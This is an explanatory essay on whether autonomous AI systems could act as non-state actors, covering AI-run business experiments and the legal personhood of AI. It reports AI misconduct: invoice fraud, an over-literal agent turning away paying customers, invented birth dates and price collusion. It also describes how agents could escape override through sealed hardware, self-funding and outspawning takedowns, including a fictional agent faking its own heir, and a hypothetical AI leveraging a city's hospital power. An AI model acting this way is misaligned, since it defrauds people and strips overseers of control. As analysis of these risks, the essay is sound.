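# Autonomous AI Systems as Non-State Actors: Legal Status, Legitimacy and Government Authority

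## What would make an AI system a non-state actor?

A non-state actor is an organised body that affects politics or the economy across a society and is neither a state nor part of one. Examples include multinational oil companies, large charities and armed groups, all of which are run by people. An AI system, meaning a machine-based system that makes decisions affecting the real or a virtual world, might come to fill the same role by controlling companies, money or industrial plant without taking orders from a person. Legislators took up part of this subject in 2026, when Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill on AI-run companies and Delaware drafted another. Most of the vocabulary comes from law and political theory written with humans in mind, so applying it to machines takes some care.

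### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, accounts or machines. For example, an agent might book a holiday, pay for it and find another flight when the airline cancels. Computer scientists define agents in very different ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions, the oldest of which covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them, including a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require more, including complex goals and limited outside control, but not beliefs or desires like a person's. Some philosophers do require such beliefs or desires. Others reserve agency for living things, and Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, cites two of them who conclude that current language models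 are not agents. A definition that requires neither humanlike beliefs nor life is more useful for questions about power, because a factory shut by an AI agent stays shut whether or not the agent believes anything.

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons. A company is a juristic person, so a company that runs a corner shop can own the building, sign a lease and lose a lawsuit separately from the shopkeeper. Fourie distinguishes this status from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties by one's own acts. A newborn baby has the status without the capacity, so she can inherit a house but cannot sell it. More unusually, an AI agent can place an order that binds the firm using it while holding no rights of its own.

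De facto authority is the ability to get people to obey orders. A passer-by who directs traffic around a crash has it, despite having no right to tell anyone where to drive. Legitimacy in the normative sense is the right to rule, and in the sociological sense it is the belief among the ruled that this right exists. When a town council sets parking fines, a philosopher may ask whether the council is entitled to set them, and a sociologist may ask whether drivers think it is.

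Sovereignty is a state's supreme legal authority within its territory and its independence from other states. Kenya, for example, sets its own income tax, and no foreign parliament can repeal it. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) describes two ways that scholars of international relations think about sovereignty. One treats it as an institution that includes states and excludes non-state actors. The other treats it as a practice, a set of tasks that states often carry out with private help, as when the European Union lets online platforms partly regulate themselves. A company can therefore do a good deal of sovereign work with no prospect of being recognized as sovereign, and an AI system could do the same.

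### Four separate questions

Four questions about a powerful AI system are easy to run together:

1. Does it act on its own?
2. Does the law recognise it as a person?
3. Do people depend on it or obey it?
4. Does it have a right to be obeyed?

The answer to any one of these four questions can be yes while the answers to the other three are no. A feral cat acts on its own, but nobody regards it as a legal person or an authority. Some software has come close to the same condition. Spore.fun, a project that started in 2024, runs AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and breed successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes how such agents can run inside sealed hardware and generate keys that even the person who launched them cannot extract. These agents are not legal persons, and no society depends on them.

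A company that exists only as an entry in a register has legal recognition, but it does nothing until a human signs something, no one relies on it, and it has no claim to anyone's obedience. New Zealand's Whanganui River, a legal person since 2017, differs because people rely on it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the river's status as a practical choice meant to improve governance where Māori and state legal traditions meet, not a claim that the river is conscious.

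People today often depend on AI systems that lack the other features of a non-state actor. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used an automated system to look for benefit fraud, and it wrongly flagged about 200,000 claims. Claimants had no real way to contest the result, because front-line staff relied on the output too, as Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet recount in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026). But officials could pause parts of the system, and they did so after public criticism. The system was not a legal person, and any right to decide a claim belonged to the department.

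A body may have a right to be obeyed even when it has neither power nor legal recognition. Suppose soldiers dissolve an elected parliament by decree. The parliament cannot meet, the new regime's courts no longer recognise it, and nobody carries out its laws. Anyone who thinks elections confer the right to rule will say that the parliament still has it. No AI system has a comparable claim. Albania's government said in 2025 that it had made an AI agent its minister for public procurement, but any authority that came with the post came from that government.

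Something is a non-state actor if it acts on its own and enough people depend on it or obey it for its choices to matter across a society. If it doesn't act on its own, it is a tool of whoever directs it. A drug cartel meets both conditions without legal recognition or a right to rule. Legal status and legitimacy affect how others should treat the actor once it exists.

### The plant operator

A hypothetical company, called the plant operator here, makes these distinctions easier to apply. It owns a power station, a data centre and an automated factory on the edge of a city. An AI system makes all the company's decisions. It sells the electricity, buys fuel and parts, signs contracts through the company's accounts and schedules the factory's machines. The company is a legal person, but the AI system is not. The example has three versions.

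- Supervised: a human board can replace the AI system on any day it likes.
- Ownerless: no human can replace the AI system, perhaps because the last person with the access keys has died. It still pays the company's taxes and obeys the courts.
- Defiant: a court orders the AI system to hand over the power station, and it ignores the order.

The city depends on the electricity in every version, but only the one in which the AI system defies the state challenges sovereignty, because the state's orders are no longer supreme inside the factory. Suppose the system then tells the city that the hospital will keep its power as long as fuel lorries keep arriving, and the city lets the lorries through. The system now has de facto authority, whether or not it has any right to make demands.

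### What counts as acting on its own

The ownerless version depends on three conditions: goals that persist, control of resources, and no human who can override the system in practice.

A system has persistent goals if it keeps pursuing them when its first approach fails. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat goal persistence as one dimension of agency, alongside the ability to operate without constant human input and the tendency to keep the same preferences from task to task. They consider all three separate from intelligence. For example, a purchasing program that tries a fourth supplier after three refusals has more goal persistence than a much more intelligent chatbot that drops a problem when the user closes the window. Boddy and Joseph propose measuring the three dimensions from a model's internal activity, though they had not tested the method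 when they published.

Control of resources has a simple financial core. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse AI systems that could pay for their own operation. Such a system funds itself once its expected revenue over some period covers its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the expected revenue, and $C$ is the total cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting computers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. Money alone does not make the agent independent, because the firm that hosts it can still switch off the machine. To escape that, the agent would have to start new copies faster than anyone could take the old ones down:

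$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

For Qu and colleagues, full self-sovereignty also requires the agent to revise its own strategies and code as conditions change. In April 2026 they still saw limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. Firms that sell cryptocurrency wallets for AI agents often set a much lower bar, describing the wallet itself as the source of autonomy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects that description because the operator can still shut down the model or its servers, even if a wallet lets the agent pay without asking for approval.

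The plant operator generates its own electricity and runs on its own data centre, so no hosting firm can switch it off. But its power station cannot be copied to another country, and the police know where it is.

The absence of human override is the hardest condition to judge from outside. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or people it acts for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. A lack of oversight is common and easy to reverse, as when someone leaves a robot vacuum cleaner running all day but can still pick it up. Loss of control is a stricter condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely such cases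 are.

The DAO is a real precedent for a system that is "extremely costly" to stop, although it was a much simpler program. It was an early decentralised autonomous organisation, a body whose rules and funds are controlled by programs on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many independent computers). Hu and Fangting note that halting it in 2016 took a disputed change to the entire network. They are more interested in how control can lapse without an attack. If an owner dies or loses the keys, the agent goes on trading because nothing in the network marks the change. Their proposed remedy is a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a human heir. They then play out attacks on it. In the last one, an agent hires people to pass identity checks, assembles a fake human heir and so inherits itself. This is design fiction and proves nothing about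 what agents can do, but it illustrates how a register could list a human owner for an agent that no human can stop.

Dependence can also weaken control. The supervised plant operator's board has the formal right to replace the AI system at any time. But if nobody else knows how to run the station, and a failed handover would black out the city, the board will probably keep the system in place. Leibo and colleagues compare an AI system deep inside critical infrastructure to a bank that is too big to fail. A supervised system could become much more like the ownerless version without any change in ownership.

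### Tool or actor?

On an older and simpler view, no AI system can be an actor, because every AI system is a tool of whoever deploys it. Leibo and colleagues think this view fails for autonomous systems, but they explain how it works for ordinary machines such as cars. The car itself is never responsible for an accident. If it runs as specified and hits someone, the driver is responsible, but if the brakes fail because the factory fitted them badly, the manufacturer may be.

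European law mostly follows this pattern. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, while the revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. Strict liability, under which a victim need not prove negligence, applies to AI products released from 9 December 2026. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the reasoning behind such rules is that an AI agent cannot owe duties, so the duties a human agent would have owed must move to someone else, such as the deployer. No court has yet ruled on an AI agent's act as such.

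There are good reasons to treat an AI system as a tool and hold its deployer responsible. Deployers have money, can change the system and respond to penalties. Investigators can often find them, too. When AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, the breach was traced to OpenAI, as the newsletter AI Frontiers noted. Ordinary intuitions assign responsibility to deployers less reliably than the doctrine does, though. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, one participant assigned none of the blame for a harm to the AI system, 12 per cent to the victim, 47 to the deployer and 41 to the user. Roughly the same figures result from giving the AI system 15 per cent, the victim 10, the deployer 40 and the user 35, then dividing the AI system's share among the other three in proportion to their own. A strict version of the tool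 view would assign all 15 to the deployer.

The tool view is hardest to apply when a system has no deployer. The owner may be dead, and the "manufacturer" may be a scattered group of volunteer programmers who know nothing about the business the system has gone into. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that agents can hire people to carry out tasks, which makes responsibility even harder to assign. Perhaps the law should forbid ownerless systems, as a defender of the tool view might argue, but a ban would not settle how to classify one that exists anyway.

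Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues offer a different challenge to the tool view, based on how institutions already behave rather than on consciousness or personhood. In their test, an entity functions as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They argue that people came to treat corporations and states as actors because it was practical to bargain with them, regulate them and hold them to account, which did not require believing that a company is conscious. Some AI systems now get the same treatment. For example, a bank freezes an account because a fraud-detection system has flagged it, and millions of drivers change their route because a navigation system has changed its advice. Markets do not qualify because they have no clear boundary and make no decisions that anyone can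 trace to a single source.

The test is rather loose, since a traffic light comes close to passing it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also list qualities that a traffic light lacks, such as inner workings that even its designers cannot fully interpret, which helps narrow the test. A more serious problem is that most of their examples show dependence on AI systems but very little autonomy. The bank, for instance, can retire its fraud-detection system. In their account of legitimacy, AI systems derive authority from the people and institutions that rely on them, which would also describe a tool that has become hard to do without.

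Much of the dispute arises because the two sides are asking different questions. Defenders of the tool view want to know who should answer for the damage, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to know whose behaviour everyone else has to plan around. Both can be right about the supervised plant operator, since the board is liable and the city still has to plan around a machine. In the ownerless and defiant versions, defenders of the tool view can't name a living person who is responsible, and the AI system no longer acts on anyone else's authority, so it would itself be the non-state actor.

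## How far can AI systems run businesses and factories without people?

No AI system yet does anything like what the plant operator does. In 2026 AI agents ran a shop and about two dozen small online businesses, and most of them lost money. Some factories and power stations already run on much simpler control software, with nobody on the floor for days or weeks until something breaks. The plant operator would have to run a business and a plant at the same time, and it would still need people for fuel, parts and repairs.

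### Online businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by letting them run real businesses, published its latest results on 5 December 2026. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models started five businesses each, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and could create more agents. The models had to think of their own products, and they could not send unsolicited messages or sell anything that a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

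| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, and it filed 21 requests for human help in a test that was supposed to involve none. Claude made nearly all the sales but paid too much for advertising. Its business with the most revenue, same-day funeral programmes, took in $338 but lost $503, the largest loss of all 15 businesses.

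Claude may be closer to breaking even than the table suggests. About 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At a 4 per cent rate and with the same prices and spending, its five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 and spent about $1,710. These figures exclude the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish, and the test covered only three days before Christmas, a short and unusual trading period.

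Running the model can cost an AI-run business much more than all its other expenses. In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They made nothing, used about $2,800 of computing and spent another $360 on real-world transactions. One model, Muse, put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours straight. Another, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers $12,431 of invoices for work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs voided at once. If the strangers had paid a third of that, the fraud would have covered the costs of all seven agents.

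Better results have come from an established business with a human owner. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a network of agents that runs three small digital businesses for Skyfall, a San Francisco startup. One business's monthly revenue has risen 127.7 per cent since Skyfall bought it, another's is 3 per cent below where it started, and the third business is too new to judge. Skyfall supplied these figures, which cover revenue, not profit. A person sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, but the agents fix some problems in their own organisation. When two of them kept passing the same website update back and forth, the system changed its rules and added a third agent to settle disagreements.

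### Andon Market

The best-documented case of an AI system managing people is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input. Luna refers the rest to a human "Board", for example when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

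People do the physical work at the store, and attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs, not Luna, is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported. The staff also use their own judgment about Luna's instructions. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk, Felix, who said it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor empty. He still thinks Luna is a decent manager, partly because it is flexible about time off.

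In August the shop dismissed a worker for the first time, though Luna played a smaller part than headlines implied. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so it kept issuing warnings and arranging training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation. A co-founder said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

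Luna forecast a profit within three months of opening, which the founders considered unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* (2026). By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. At that rate the rest would run out around the spring of 2027, two years before the lease ends, though it could last longer because some of the early spending presumably went on opening the shop. Andon Market was still trading in November, when Quinn used it to introduce Delaware's draft law in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

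### Earlier experiments

Andon Market grew out of Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. The model could find suppliers, set prices and answer customers, but it lost money in the first phase because customers talked it into discounts and its mistakes accumulated. Results improved in the second phase, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra agents were all introduced at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped. The improvement was also limited, as reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar machine to give away its entire stock.

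Vending-Bench is a simulated version of the same business. In the current edition, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its average final bank balance over five runs. The simulation includes suppliers who act against the model's interests, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, so the leader made about a quarter of that.

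Models do much better in this simulation than in real trade. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its starting money about 31 times in the simulation, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in the December test of real businesses. This is probably partly because the simulated machine already has a location and a product that passers-by want, whereas models running the real businesses had to find both a product and buyers. The simulations also show how models treat each other. In a competitive version, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

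### How software can pay for its own computing

In all these experiments a company held the lease or supplied the bank account, and it could stop the agent at any time. Software can also hold money without a bank. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes three steps by which an agent might do so and keep itself running.

1. The agent creates a key that only it controls. Cryptocurrency belongs, in practice, to whoever knows a secret number, the private key. The agent can generate this number inside a sealed chip of the kind that Spore.fun's agents use, known as a trusted execution environment. The chip also produces a proof of which program is running inside, so outsiders can check that nobody has changed it.
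2. It rents a computer. Networks such as io.net and Phala match programs with thousands of independently owned machines and pay the owners in digital tokens. The agent sends a payment from its wallet, and no one asks for a passport or a bank account.
3. It spreads its records and rules over a blockchain, so no single computer can erase the agent's money or change the rules that govern it. This works whether or not any law recognises the agent or the DAO behind it.

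Hu and Rong call the result "sovereignty", a term they use much more narrowly than political theorists do, to mean that no single party can end the system's existence. They also call this non-overrideability, and say its degree depends on the agent's infrastructure rather than its intelligence, so even a highly intelligent agent on an ordinary cloud service has very little of it. Their strongest example is Spore.fun, whose developers cannot shut down its agents. Truth Terminal, an agent that obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, had less because it depended on a social media account that the platform could suspend.

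Non-overrideability is weaker than it sounds. It rules out a shutdown by one party and leaves open a shutdown by several acting together, as happened to The DAO in 2016. Hu and Rong accept this. They also divide the infrastructure into six layers (cables, internet protocols, the blockchain, the rental network, the sealed chip and the agent itself) and note that a failure in any layer can stop the agent. If the layers fail independently, the chance that the agent survives a given year is the product of the chances for each layer:

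$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_6$$

If each layer had a 95 per cent chance of lasting the year, the agent would have only about a 74 per cent chance. Spare machines can make a layer more reliable, but they can't replace a missing layer.

Some of the layers also protect an agent less than Hu and Rong suggest. A sealed chip stops the owner of a computer from reading the program, but she can still unplug the computer, and the agent then survives only if a copy with access to the same key is running elsewhere. Researchers have also broken the seal, using an attack known as Foreshadow in 2018 to extract secrets from Intel's version. The computers that maintain the Ethereum blockchain can refuse particular transactions without violating its rules, though Hu and Rong write that computers maintaining a blockchain cannot. After the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service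 that hides where cryptocurrency came from, most new Ethereum blocks for some months came through intermediaries that left out its transactions. This slowed the transactions but did not stop them, because other participants accepted them.

Lack of money is probably the tightest limit on how long AI agents can operate without people. Even an agent that nobody can switch off stops when it cannot pay for computing, and the trading results above suggest that most current agents would run out of money quickly unless people gave them more or bought their tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models showed early signs of the abilities they would need to operate outside their developers' control, but were not capable enough to do so.

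The plant operator could keep its savings and a spare copy of its software on such a network, but its turbines and machine tools would have to stay at the plant.

### Factories, grids and data centres

Factories that run without workers on the floor are older than modern AI. Since 2001, robots at a FANUC plant near Mount Fuji in Japan have built other robots, working unsupervised for as long as 30 days at a time. In 2024, Xiaomi opened a factory in Beijing that can make about 10 million phones a year. The company says its lines run around the clock without production workers. Such factories make a narrow range of goods from parts of a known size and quality. Engineers still design the lines, change them for each new product and repair the robots.

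Electricity grids are similarly automated. Many hydroelectric stations and substations have no staff on site, and software adjusts generators' output every few seconds to match demand. People in control rooms watch the grid day and night, and they are most useful when the automation can't cope. Software that works very well on normal days may have had little exposure to large blackouts. After Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, operators restarted hydroelectric stations, brought in electricity from France and Morocco, and reconnected the network piece by piece into the next morning.

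Data centres can go longest without a visit. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with more than 850 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it there for two years, with nobody able to go in for repairs. The servers failed at one-eighth of the rate of a comparable group on land, perhaps because the container held dry nitrogen and nobody bumped into the equipment. Microsoft later ended the project, but it showed that a data centre can keep running with its broken machines switched off, losing capacity slowly. The container still needed a power cable from the shore.

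A power station can't decline so gradually. Makers of large gas turbines typically want engineers to open the hot section for inspection after about 24,000 hours, which is less than three years of continuous running. The work involves cranes, specialist crews and parts from a handful of manufacturers. General-purpose robots cannot yet do it, and an AI manager may also misunderstand its surroundings. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover built into the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk recognised the mistake, but a robot given a similar instruction in a power station might have carried it out.

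AI-run businesses also depend on people for paperwork. In the United States, a large source of air pollution needs an operating permit, usually renewed every five years, and a responsible official must certify that the plant complies. AI systems met smaller obstacles of this kind in the December business test. Gemini 4 Neon twice invented a date of birth for online sign-up forms, while Claude refused to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses.

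### Which dependencies could the plant operator drop?

| What people supply | Could the plant operator do without it? |
|---|---|
| Everyday business decisions | Yes, but current agents would probably lose money |
| Computing | Yes for some years, until too many servers fail |
| Running the factory | Yes for days or weeks, if the product stays the same |
| Fuel | Only until its store runs out; solar panels and batteries would help, but people would have to install them |
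| Repairs and inspections | No, though it could hire contractors |
| Spare parts and computer chips | No |
| Permits and official signatures | Not while it obeys the law |
| Banking | Partly, if its suppliers accept cryptocurrency |
| Customers | No |

Most of these can be bought from more than one seller. Andon Labs' agents have already shown they can recruit. At a café the company runs, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. A profitable plant operator could likewise depend on people without depending on any particular person. If one repair firm refused to work for it, it could call another. Permits are different because only the government can issue them.

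The ownerless version of the plant operator could therefore keep operating for years if it made a profit and found someone to sign its forms. The defiant version could ignore the permits, but it would still need fuel deliveries and repair crews. How long it lasted would depend on how much fuel it had stored and whether others were still willing to trade with it. Their willingness might change once the city began to worry about its electricity.

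## Is an AI system a person in law anywhere?

No major legal system treats an AI system as a person. An AI system cannot own money or be sued in its own name. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reviews the law on injuries, copyright and AI safety, and finds that courts and legislatures class AI systems as objects wherever they have addressed the question. If an AI system runs a company that operates a power plant, the company therefore owns the AI system just as it owns the turbines. If a supplier delivers bad fuel, only the company can sue, though the AI system can draft the claim.

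American courts can hear cases in which the named defendant is property. The Supreme Court decided *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828, and in 1941 a lower court heard a case against packages of "Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". Such cases let a court decide who gets the goods when the owner is absent or unknown, but they give the goods no rights or duties. A government could probably use the same procedure to seize the machines of an ownerless AI system. The nearest thing to a ruling on whether a machine can be a defendant is a federal appeals court's aside in a 1984 case about baseball pitching machines that "robots cannot be sued".

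### The Thaler cases

Many of the direct rulings on this question come from a campaign by Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist. In 2018 he applied for UK patents on a food container and an emergency light beacon. He later named DABUS, an AI system he owned, as the inventor of both.

Thaler lost at every stage. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person, and said that his AI system, DABUS, was "not a person at all, let alone a natural person". Thaler also argued that he owned whatever DABUS invented, as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court replied that this rule applies to physical things, and an invention is not one.

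The judgment is narrower than it seems. Thaler never argued that DABUS was a legal person, so the court did not have to decide that point. The court also assumed, without investigating, that DABUS had come up with the container and the beacon. It was interpreting the Patents Act 1977, which Parliament could amend.

Two days after the judgment, Thaler named himself as the inventor on a related application. The patent office's lawyer had told the Supreme Court that the office would not have objected if he had done so from the start. But Thaler attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention on its own, and the High Court of England and Wales (2025) dismissed his appeal that September in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. In November the court refused him permission to appeal further, though he could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

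Thaler's American copyright case concerned a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", which he said another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, had made by itself. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, held that copyright law requires a human author. According to the National Law Review's *Human Authorship Required*, one of its reasons was that copyright is property, which a machine cannot own. The court assumed this last point without arguing for it, which shows how settled the point is. On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place but does not endorse it. Thaler had also lost an American patent case in 2022.

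Thaler had more success in a few countries. South Africa accepted a DABUS patent application, probably because its office checks little beyond the application's form, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year. Germany's top civil court let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, according to the law firm Keystone Law. None of these decisions let DABUS own anything. Thaler always wanted the patents for himself, and DABUS would have remained his property even if he had won every case.

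### What legal personhood consists of

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights, duties and capacities that lawmakers can combine in different ways. Existing legal persons already have different bundles. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) builds on Kurki's theory because it would let a legislature give an AI system some capacities and withhold others.

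| Capacity | Company | Newborn baby | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make contracts | Yes, through whoever acts for it | No | Only on someone else's behalf |
| Sue | Yes | Yes, through an adult | No |
| Owe damages | Yes | Almost never | No |

Under Roman law, a slave was not a legal person but could run a business with a fund called the *peculium*, which still belonged to his master. Chesterman (2026) reports in *From Slaves to Synths?* that some scholars see this as a model for AI systems, which could trade with a set sum of money while remaining property.

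Alexander and colleagues doubt that such mixtures last. They point to slavery, where the law treated enslaved people as persons for some purposes and as objects for others, and so became full of contradictions. They also cite a New York judge who, in a 2015 case about chimpanzees, described personhood as all-or-nothing. Their view conflicts only partly with the bundle theory, because they accept that a baby and a company are both persons even though they hold different bundles. They object to anything that is partly a person and partly an object.

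### Why grant it?

Chesterman distinguishes two grounds for making something a legal person. The instrumental ground is that its personhood is useful to others. Medieval guilds and trading companies, for example, became legal persons so that they could outlive their members and limit their risks. The inherent ground is that the entity deserves personhood, as a human being does.

A state's reason for granting legal personhood affects whether it can later withdraw it. A court can dissolve a company, or make its owners pay its debts if they used it for fraud, because the company's rights exist for other people's benefit. A state has no similar power over a human being's basic rights.

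Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI systems persons, but that none has to and none should at present. He sees little practical need, since software can already place binding orders for its users. Personhood could also do harm. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which owns nothing. On the argument that AI systems might deserve personhood for their own sake, he warns that people see minds in machines too easily. In the 1960s, users of Eliza, a program that mostly rephrased what they typed, often believed it understood them even after learning how it worked. That is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but it does not rule out that some AI system could deserve protection.

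### Three options for future systems

Alexander and colleagues compare three ways to classify more advanced AI systems and judge each by how well it would keep the law free of contradictions.

Continuing to treat AI systems as legal objects would require the least new law. Legislatures could address unpredictable harms by making companies strictly liable or requiring them to buy insurance. Alexander and colleagues consider this adequate for the chatbots of 2025, although some rulings already look awkward. That year, one American judge compared the way Anthropic's model Claude learns to the way a human author learns, while the Copyright Office maintained that only a legal person can hold a copyright. Alexander and colleagues expect worse problems when people try to marry companion robots or leave them money. The inheritance problem seems manageable, though, because people already leave money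 for their pets' care with a human trustee in charge of it, and a trustee could do the same for a robot.

The second option is to attach a juristic person to an AI system, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui River. On Alexander and colleagues' account, the legal person there is an organisation of people with duties towards the river, and the river remains an object. An AI system's juristic person would likewise need people to act for it, and the ownerless plant operator has none. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, fears that firms would use such persons to shield themselves. A firm could set up an AI entity to take risks that the firm would not take in its own name, and let it go bankrupt when something went wrong.

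Brensing's proposal is a version of this option designed to prevent such abuse. The lower of its two tiers is an operating company through which the AI system owns assets and signs contracts, but only for a stated purpose. The upper tier is a holding company, controlled by humans, that bears ultimate liability and can reverse the arrangement. Brensing appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm justifies action before the science is certain, and does not claim that AI systems are conscious. He is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

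The structure deals with the bankruptcy problem if the holding company has enough money to pay. But it works only while humans control the holding company, and Brensing's main argument for a new legal category is that existing rules fail when no human is really in control. The supervised plant operator could easily adopt his structure because it has a human board, but the ownerless version would have nobody to run the upper tier. Brensing also hopes that AI systems would gain more freedom as they earned trust. Alexander and colleagues reject one version of that path because they think a juristic person can never become the kind of person a human being is. The precautionary principle can also support the opposite policy, since giving property to AI systems could be hard to undo.

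The third option is to recognise some AI systems as non-fictional persons, a category that now contains only human beings. The law recognises such persons rather than creating them, and gives them a legal identity, as it does when it registers a birth. That identity brings rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. In the journal version of their paper, Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour this option for at least some advanced systems, provided that they are distinct individuals. Today's language models would remain objects. They think that as machines come to act and look more like people, courts will find it harder to treat them as objects without contradicting themselves. This argument does not depend on the machines being conscious.

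People would lose the most control over AI systems under this option. A company could hardly own an AI system that had a right not to be a slave, and switching it off might count as killing it. Brakel adds that an AI system can be copied thousands of times overnight, which would make "one person, one vote" unworkable if such persons could vote. Requiring each system to be a distinct individual helps only a little, since two copies may become distinct as soon as they start doing different work. The option might also exclude the most powerful systems, because it is meant for humanlike machines. A companion robot might qualify while the AI system running the plant operator, which need not resemble a human, remained an object.

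### Electronic persons and a robot citizen

The European Parliament came closest to proposing that AI systems become legal persons. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 the Parliament opposed legal personality for AI. The Commission later drafted a directive to help people harmed by AI claim compensation from companies, but withdrew it in 2025.

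Also in 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. Chesterman describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a silicone face, and regards both the citizenship and the Parliament's request as publicity stunts. That seems fair about the citizenship but a little harsh on the request, which was a formal one for legislation. No court appears to have had to enforce any rights based on Sophia's citizenship.

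### American bans

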